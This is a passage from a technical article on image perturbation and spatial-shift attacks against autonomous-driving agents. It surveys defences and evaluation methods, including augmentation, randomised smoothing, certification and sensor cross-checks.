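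Scoring whole drives avoids two of the problems with the toolbox attack. The score measures what happened to the car, so the search needs no artificial classes. And because one combination applies for the whole drive, errors cannot cancel from frame to frame. Hamdi and colleagues needed a generative network partly because their settings have many dimensions, but a rotation and shift has only three parameters, so a grid search would be enough. Each candidate requires its own drive, so trying 775 candidates on a two-minute route takes about 26 hours of simulated driving, and more if the tester repeats each drive to average out chance.

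### Blur, colour strips and ghost objects

More recent experiments have attacked stronger agents, but with other kinds of alteration. Wong and colleagues placed patches in the scene. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested three attacks on Transfuser and Interfuser, two agents that combine three cameras with LiDAR. The attacks changed only the camera images. The attacker could not query the agent, so it could not use the agent to search for the worst alteration of each frame.

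One attack imitates the blur from a disturbed stabiliser, and another uses Liao and colleagues' simulation to add coloured strips. The third adds faint patterns that cause object detectors to find objects that do not exist, changing each pixel value by at most 4 or 8.

None of the three moves the lane within the picture, so none is a spatial transformation. The simulation of the disturbed stabiliser included only blur, not a shift of the whole frame.

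Sahu and colleagues ran the drives in CARLA's synchronous mode at 20 frames a second, on one 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. They altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame. Without an attack, Transfuser had a driving score of 100. Interfuser scored 74 because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. The table gives the scores under attack.

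| Alteration | Transfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.13 | 18 | 36 | 1.5 | 26 | 70 |
| Colour strips, low severity | 13 | 13 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| Colour strips, medium | 70 | 100 | 22 | 100 | 42 | 70 |
| Colour strips, high | 0.26 | 100 | 22 | 60 | 13 | 100 |
| Ghost objects, limit 4 | 23 | 1.1 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
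| Ghost objects, limit 8 | 5.4 | 22 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 42 |

Continuous blur reduced both scores by at least 98%, close to the headline figure of up to 99%. Transfuser's infraction penalty fell to 0.0019, about what a dozen collisions with other vehicles would produce, and Interfuser covered 9% of the route. Under severe colour strips on every frame, Transfuser completed 0.26% of the route, or about 3 metres. These failures occurred even though the LiDAR data was intact.

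The other scores follow no clear pattern. Transfuser scored 13 when mild strips appeared on every fourth frame and 100 when severe strips appeared equally often. Interfuser scored 100 in three of its 18 attack conditions, higher than its score without an attack. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a strip happens to cover something important in the image.

Chance events in the traffic may explain the differences just as well. Many of the scores are what a single drive with a few infractions would produce. On a completed route, one collision with a vehicle gives a score of 60, two give 36 (0.6 × 0.6) and three give 21.6. Averages over several drives would rarely match these values, so each condition probably consisted of one drive. A single chance collision would then lower the score by 40 points, and one or two collisions could account for most differences in the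 table. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to explain this way, particularly since it occurred with both agents and the scores recovered steadily as the blurred frames became less frequent.

The lane deviations show how these attacks differ from a spatial one. Without an attack, the cars were on average 0.23 metres (Transfuser) and 0.14 metres (Interfuser) from the middle of the lane. Continuous blur raised these averages to 1.47 and 5.13 metres. When only every fourth frame was blurred, the averages were 0.13 and 0.10 metres, slightly lower than without an attack, but the cars still had collisions or other infractions, and their driving scores fell to 18 and 26.

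When the picture is shifted, other vehicles and traffic lights remain visible, so the agent should still be able to react to them, but the whole lane appears in the wrong place and the car should follow it. Intermittent shifts should lose most of their effect. If an attacker shifts every fourth frame by ten pixels, the steering should respond roughly to the average shift of 2.5 pixels. By the earlier geometry, a car that aims 20 metres ahead would then settle about 0.26 metres off centre, compared with 1.04 metres if every frame were shifted.

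Blur scores therefore cannot replace a spatial test. Both agents would be good subjects for one, but Transfuser is the better choice because the other agent runs out of time on this route even without an attack, which would make an effect harder to see. Turning all three simulated cameras by 3 degrees without updating the stored calibration would show whether the LiDAR corrects for a shifted lane.

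## Defending against spatial transformations and checking the defence

Developers can train the driving network on moved images, prove limits on how far its output can change, or monitor the cameras for signs that the picture has moved. Training and proofs help when the network overreacts to a small movement, but much less when it correctly follows a lane that appears in the wrong place. The car has to compare the picture with other information, such as data from a motion sensor or a second camera, to detect that the lane is misplaced.

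### Training on rotated and shifted images

Random augmentation applies a random rotation and shift from the attack space to each training image. Engstrom and colleagues compared it with worst-of-10 training, which uses the worst of ten random transformations of each image. This takes ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of the usual one of each, so training takes about six times as long.

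They also tried majority voting, which needs no change to the training. The classifier labels several copies of each image, each randomly shifted by up to 5% of the image size and rotated by up to 15 degrees, and outputs the most common label. The running time grows with the number of copies.

The table gives accuracy under the full grid search. Where two versions were trained, one with rotations of up to 30 degrees and the other with up to 40, it shows the better one.

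| Defence | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Voting alone | 7.9% | 40.2% |
| Random augmentation | 61.7% | 33.9% |
| Random augmentation and voting | 76.5% | 47.0% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 71.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst-of-10 training and voting | 81.5% | 56% |

On ImageNet, random augmentation barely helped against the grid search, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76% to 66%. Worst-of-10 training kept that accuracy at 76%. On MNIST, voting reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack from 26% to 19%. One possible reason is that the attacker may already have turned the image by 30 degrees, so some of the copies used for voting are turned by up to 45 degrees.

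Sehwag and colleagues reached a different conclusion about augmentation. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training with one random transformation per image gave about the same accuracy as worst-of-10 training, with and without an attack, and took a sixth of the computation. But their test was easier, with ten classes instead of a thousand and an attacker who tried 50 settings instead of 775. Their baseline also lacked the random crops of standard training, which makes any augmentation look better. In Engstrom and colleagues' results, augmentation adds about 2 percentage points to the accuracy of a standard ImageNet network but 17 to that of one trained without crops. A developer can reasonably start with augmentation and switch to worst-of-10 training if a grid search still finds many failures.

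Training protects a network best against the transformations used in that training. When Sehwag and colleagues trained on one geometric transformation, accuracy under attack by the others rose by an average of 21 points on the ten-class subset but only 10 on full ImageNet. They also trained a single network on all 24 of their image changes, picking one at random for each image. Its average accuracy under attack rose from 21.4% to 50.0%, and its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 68.4% to 71.8%. A car's developer cannot know whether an attacker will use a film, a lens or code, and so has good reason to mix transformations in the same way.

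### The conflict with pixel noise

Training against pixel noise defends poorly against spatial transformations. It lowered the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST classifier under the grid search from 26% to 1%. On CIFAR10, it raised accuracy under attack from 3% to 6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) argue in *You can't have it all* that robustness to rotations and shifts conflicts with robustness to pixel noise. They trained classifiers on four image datasets and found that robustness to pixel noise fell as they widened the range of random rotations and shifts used in training. When they trained against stronger noise instead, fewer predicted labels stayed the same under random rotations and shifts.

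They also offer a proof based on an artificial dataset, in which each input has one feature that matches the label with probability p and many weak features whose order a spatial transformation changes. They conclude that a classifier that is right with probability at least 1 − η under noise can fall to chance accuracy on transformed inputs as p approaches 1/2 and η approaches 0.

These two limits cannot occur together. The permitted noise is large enough to reverse all the weak features, so no classifier can guarantee an accuracy above p, and η is at least 1 − p. A classifier that uses only the first feature reaches exactly p on unaltered, noisy and transformed inputs (with more than 16 weak features, the noise is too small to flip the first one). The example shows that noise robustness conflicts with ordinary accuracy, but not that it must conflict with spatial robustness.

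The case for a trade-off therefore rests on the experiments, which strengthened one kind of robustness at a time. When Sehwag and colleagues trained for both together, adding pixel noise to their 24 image changes reduced robustness to those changes by only 1% to 5%, while accuracy under noise rose from 0% to 64%. A developer can therefore get most of both kinds of robustness at their small noise limit of 2 brightness steps out of 255, though a conflict may still appear at higher limits.

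### Moving the target with the image

A classifier's label can stay the same during augmentation, but the training software has to move a waypoint in image coordinates with the picture, which it can do with the same formula it applies to the pixels. If the network outputs a path in metres, the software has to turn the path by about 3 degrees for a ten-pixel shift on the 384-pixel frame.

This kind of training can fix a network whose waypoints jump seven pixels after a two-pixel shift, but it cannot stop the car from following a shifted lane. The network learns to follow that lane from the moved targets.

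A developer might instead keep the original path as the target so that the network learns to ignore shifts, but this can also weaken its response to real turns, which produce much the same picture. Suppose the lane appears ten pixels to the right in a set of training frames, half of them from real turns and half from shifted images. The target is ten pixels for the real turns and zero for the shifted images, so a network that minimises squared error will output five, which is half the correction needed after a real turn.

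A weaker steering response slows the car's drift under a constant attack, but the car still drifts just as far. It keeps steering until the lane appears in the middle of the picture, which happens 1.04 metres off centre if the controller aims 20 metres ahead.

Training with unmoved targets can work if the network can distinguish a turn of the car from a shifted frame. It can use a visible bonnet, which stays in place when the car turns but moves when someone shifts the frame. It can also use earlier frames combined with the car's measured turning rate.

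Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, describe their work as the first adversarial training of complete driving models. They add noise at the input of each stage (perception, prediction and planning) and choose it to raise the combined loss of all stages, since noise that targets each stage's own loss may pull in contradictory directions. Their method beat common forms of adversarial training by 5% to 10% on the nuScenes dataset, but the attacks used noise rather than spatial transformations. A spatial version could use the same combined loss to pick the most damaging of several transformations, with the training targets moved to match.

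Voting needs a similar correction, so the software has to shift each copy's waypoints back by the amount it shifted that copy before taking the median. This smooths out erratic reactions, but it doesn't remove an attacker's own shift, because every copy contains it. Ten copies also take the whole interval between frames to process, unless the computer processes them in parallel.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* that random geometric changes used as a defence can make a driving output less accurate. They attacked the network that OpenPilot uses to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead by altering pixels on that vehicle. As a defence, they applied random changes such as resizing and padding to each frame. Within 20 metres, this reduced the average error under the strongest attack from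 34.45 to 5.04 metres. At 60 to 80 metres, however, the defended network underestimated the distance by an average of 21 metres. Even under mild random noise, its error was 24 metres, compared with 0.14 metres without the defence.

They attribute this to distant vehicles occupying few pixels. Resizing also changes a vehicle's apparent distance, so the software would have to rescale the output to match.

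### Guarantees from random shifts

Randomised smoothing can prove that no harmful setting lies between the points tried in a grid search, which the search itself cannot do, but the proof applies only to a modified classifier. The defender picks a distribution of random transformations, and this smoothed classifier outputs the label that the original network gives most often across them. The method resembles voting, but the defender uses enough transformed copies of the image to estimate the label probabilities reliably.

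For pixel noise drawn from a normal distribution, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee. The same reasoning applies to random shifts, provided that successive shifts add up exactly. If σ is the standard deviation of the random shifts in each direction, the label cannot change under any shift shorter than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

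Here p_A is the probability of the most common label, p_B is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 10 pixels, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 12.8 pixels.

The guarantee holds because shifts add together. If the attacker shifts the image by 10 pixels and the defender adds a random shift, the total shift is random and centred on 10 pixels instead of 0. The two bell curves overlap enough that the probability of the top label cannot fall from 90% to below 61%. With an attack of 12.8 pixels it could fall to 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

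The defender has to estimate p_A from samples. Even if all 100 random copies receive the same label, the defender can claim with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.93. Processing the copies at 5 milliseconds each takes half a second, or ten camera frames. The network also has to work on heavily shifted images, since a standard deviation of 10 pixels produces occasional shifts of 20 or 30.

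Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice equals applying it once with another setting. For example, shifting by 3 pixels and then by 4 is the same as shifting by 7, as long as no content leaves the frame. Rotations are not resolvable because nearly every rotation needs interpolation, which blurs the image each time. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel also need interpolation. Shifting the earlier lane line, one pixel wide with a brightness of 0.9 on asphalt of 0.3, by one whole pixel leaves it intact, but shifting it twice by half a pixel spreads it over three pixels with brightnesses of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.45. Similarly, two rotations of 5 degrees blur the image more than one of 10.

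Li and colleagues handle rotations by computing an upper limit on this interpolation error. They sample many angles, bound how much the image can change between neighbouring samples, and require the smoothed classifier to also withstand the remaining error. On ImageNet, this method proved the label correct for 30.4% of images under every rotation of up to 30 degrees. By comparison, the best network that Engstrom and colleagues trained kept 61% accuracy under a grid search over rotations alone. The networks differ, but part of the gap probably consists of images that are robust even though the method cannot prove it.

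The strength of a guarantee depends on how the defender bounds the error. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) distinguishes heuristic, distributional and individual guarantees. A distributional guarantee relies on error measurements from similar images, whereas an individual guarantee covers the specific image being classified. A car on an unfamiliar road would need an individual guarantee. *General Lipschitz* (2023) extends smoothing to combinations of resolvable transformations, but it also needs many passes through the network.

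The random settings could also be camera angles instead of pixel offsets, which would suit films and knocked mounts better. Successive rotations about one axis add up, apart from interpolation errors and image content lost at the edges. With a standard deviation of 3 degrees and the same two probabilities, the radius would be about 3.8 degrees. Sideways camera movement is harder to cover because the change in the image depends on each object's distance.

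A planned path has no class label, so the software can take the median of the outputs instead of a majority vote. Suppose it shifts the copies randomly with σ = 10 pixels, then shifts each copy's waypoint back before taking the median. By the same bell-curve argument, a 5-pixel attack can move the median no further than the 31st or 69th percentile of the original outputs, plus the 5 pixels of the attack itself. Smoothing can therefore limit a network's excess reaction to the attack, but it does not remove the shift of the lane.

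### Guarantees from bounds on each pixel

DeepG, another certification method, proves a property of the original network and needs no random copies. As the image rotates through a range of angles, each pixel's brightness follows a curve. DeepG encloses each curve between two straight lines, and a separate program calculates what scores the network could give each label for any image between the lines. If the correct label's lowest possible score exceeds every other label's highest, no rotation in that range of angles can change the label.

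Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how DeepG finds the lower line:

1. It samples some angles and fits a line that lies just below the brightness at all of them.
2. It calculates how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change.
3. It uses this rate to lower the line wherever the curve might dip beneath it between samples.

Suppose the gap is 0.05 at an angle of 1 degree and can change by at most 0.04 per degree. The gap is then at least 0.01 between 0 and 2 degrees, so the line is valid. If the gap could change by 0.08 per degree, it might reach −0.03. DeepG would then split the range, check each half, and lower the line by any amount still needed.

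The bounds are precise but slow to compute. In tests reported in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023), DeepG took about 2 seconds for one MNIST digit. A colour frame of 384 by 160 pixels has 235 times as many values, so at the same rate DeepG would take nearly 8 minutes per frame, not including the time to analyse the network.

Cohen and colleagues replaced DeepG's iterative steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel, which made the calculation up to 526 times faster at equal precision. At that best-case speed, the frame would take about a second. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and aim to verify networks that detect runways during landing, a task similar to finding a lane. However, their published method covers image classification. Certifying a driving network would require replacing the comparison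 of labels with a limit on waypoints, for example that each stays within two pixels of its expected position in the transformed image.

### Checking the picture against other information

On an open road, a defence can compare the horizon in the image with readings from the car's motion sensors. The horizon's height and tilt show how the camera points relative to gravity, and the sensors measure the body's pitch and roll. If the horizon tilts by 5 degrees while the body stays level, something has rotated the image or the camera. A vertical shift of 3 pixels on the example frame looks like a pitch of 0.9 degrees. Buildings and trees often hide the horizon, and the check can't detect a sideways shift, which doesn't change the horizon's height or tilt.

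Software can detect a sideways shift of the image by checking the vanishing point, where the lane lines of a straight road appear to meet. When the car drives parallel to its lane, this point should stay at a fixed place in the image. Under a constant ten-pixel shift, the point is still ten pixels out of place after the car has settled off centre. A single reading is unreliable because drivers and software constantly make small steering corrections. If the car's heading varies by 1 degree, readings scatter by about 3.4 pixels, but the average of 25 independent readings is accurate to about 0.7 pixels, which is enough to detect a ten-pixel shift. However, the car may leave its lane before the software has 25 readings.

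A faster check compares how much the scene appears to turn between frames with the turn the gyroscope measures. A sudden ten-pixel shift looks like a turn of 3 degrees in a twentieth of a second, which no car can make. An attacker can evade this check by increasing the shift slowly.

Cars with several cameras can compare the areas where their views overlap. If an attacker puts a distorting film over one camera, a pole or parked car appears in a different direction in that camera's image than in the image from the camera next to it. Malicious code on the driving computer could shift the images from all the front cameras equally, so that they still agree, but a comparison with LiDAR would reveal the shift.

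Online recalibration estimates each camera's direction from recent images and updates the stored pose. It corrects for a knocked mount or a fixed film without determining whether an attack has occurred. It helps only if the agent uses the stored pose or the software straightens the image before the network receives it.

Recalibration has to be slow, or it would treat every bend as a displaced camera, and an attacker can exploit the delay. A sudden ten-pixel shift can take the car to the lane line in about 2.3 seconds. With a time constant of 60 seconds, recalibration would have removed only 4% of the error by then. An attacker can also hold a shift until the software has adapted and then remove it. This leaves the car with the opposite error even though the picture is normal again. If the shift instead grows by 0.1 pixels a second, the same recalibration lags behind it by 6 pixels, or 0.63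 metres at a distance of 20 metres. Limiting the total correction, and raising an alarm at the limit, would eventually stop such a drift.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon against motion sensors | Rotations and vertical shifts | Sideways shifts; local bends; hidden horizons |
| Average vanishing point | Constant sideways shifts | Brief or alternating shifts; bends away from the lane lines |
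| Turn between frames against gyroscope | Sudden shifts | Slow drift; shifts present from the start |
| Overlapping cameras | A change to one camera | The same shift on all of them; bends outside the overlap |
| Online recalibration | Fixed shifts, after a delay | The first seconds of an attack; local bends |

A flow field that bends one lane marking or sign may pass every check in the table. Tests should therefore include at least one local distortion, even if the main threat is a film or a knocked mount.

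### A learned detector

Developers can also train a network to recognise altered frames. Sahu and colleagues built one, called AD², to protect the CARLA agents they had attacked. It takes the current and previous frames from three cameras with overlapping views. A small convolutional network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One transformer block then compares the three cameras, and another compares the two time steps. The final layer assigns one of four labels: normal, blurred, ghost objects or coloured strips. The detector needs no access to the driving agent's internals.

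AD² was trained on 11,210 samples from one route and correctly labelled all 4,450 test samples from another. CyberDet, an earlier detector with about 20 times as many parameters, reached 98.1% accuracy. AD² took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card, so it would add almost nothing to a car's reaction time.

A perfect score on one route is limited evidence, because the test contained only the three attacks used in training, and none of them moves the picture. A frame with a constant shift still looks like a normal street, matches the previous frame and, if all cameras shift equally, matches the other views. When Sahu and colleagues tried to detect attacks as general anomalies, blur stood out from normal images, but ghost objects and strips did not. A small shift would probably be at least as hard to detect. A tester could check this by adding shifted frames to the training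 set and keeping some kinds of movement only for the test.

The car also needs a safe response to an alarm. Sahu and colleagues suggest a backup controller that would bring the car to a safe stop, but they leave this to future work. An attacker who can trigger the alarm at will could use such a controller to stop the car anywhere, so slowing down or relying on other sensors may be a better first response.

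### Judging a defence

A defence should be tested against an attacker who knows about it. The blur defence against flow fields, for example, failed once Xiao and colleagues built it into the attack. For a trained network, the test should search more widely than the training did, such as over the full grid after worst-of-10 training. For a monitor, the search should discard every transformation that would raise an alarm and keep the most harmful of the rest. Sahu and colleagues assumed an attacker who did not know about AD². They argue that sound or electromagnetic signals are hard to control precisely enough to evade it, but an attacker with code in the camera does not have this difficulty.

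The tester can convert a monitor's tolerance into metres. In the earlier example, the controller aims 20 metres ahead and the car has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If the monitor misses shifts of up to 6 pixels, a constant attack leaves the car 0.63 metres off centre, still in its lane. Slowly alternating the shift between left and right could double that to 1.25 metres. To keep the car in its lane under both attacks, the monitor has to detect shifts above about 4 pixels, or 1.2 degrees.

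The test should also include transformations outside the training range. Different borders, perspective changes, scaling and local bends matter as much as larger angles. Training with one type of border protects less well against another, and a film leaves no border.

Measuring false alarms requires a separate set of attack-free drives over speed bumps, hill crests and rough surfaces and under hard braking. A bump that pitches the car by 2 degrees moves the picture by nearly 7 pixels, and a heavy load in the boot may tilt the camera by a degree for the whole journey. The tester should count alarms per hour instead of per frame, because a camera at 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour. AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, but this is compatible with a rate of 0.17%, or about 120 an hour. A monitor that waits for several suspicious frames in a row will raise fewer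 false alarms, but it has only a second or two before a ten-pixel shift moves the car to the lane line.

A defended agent also has to drive as well as the original when it is not under attack. Chen and colleagues retrained OpenPilot's network on a mixture of attacked images, which reduced its error in estimating distances within 20 metres from 34.45 to 5.84 metres under the strongest attack. But at 60 to 80 metres, the retrained network underestimated distances by an average of 43 metres on images with only mild random noise. A car with that error would brake for vehicles that are still far away. Their image-processing defences also took about 20 milliseconds per frame, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 28 centimetres.

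Average scores can hide a defence's drawbacks, so the tester should compare the defended and original agents on each measure separately. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's safety controller for the agent's smaller losses under attack, but the controller also caused needless stops that made the agent run out of time when there was no attack.
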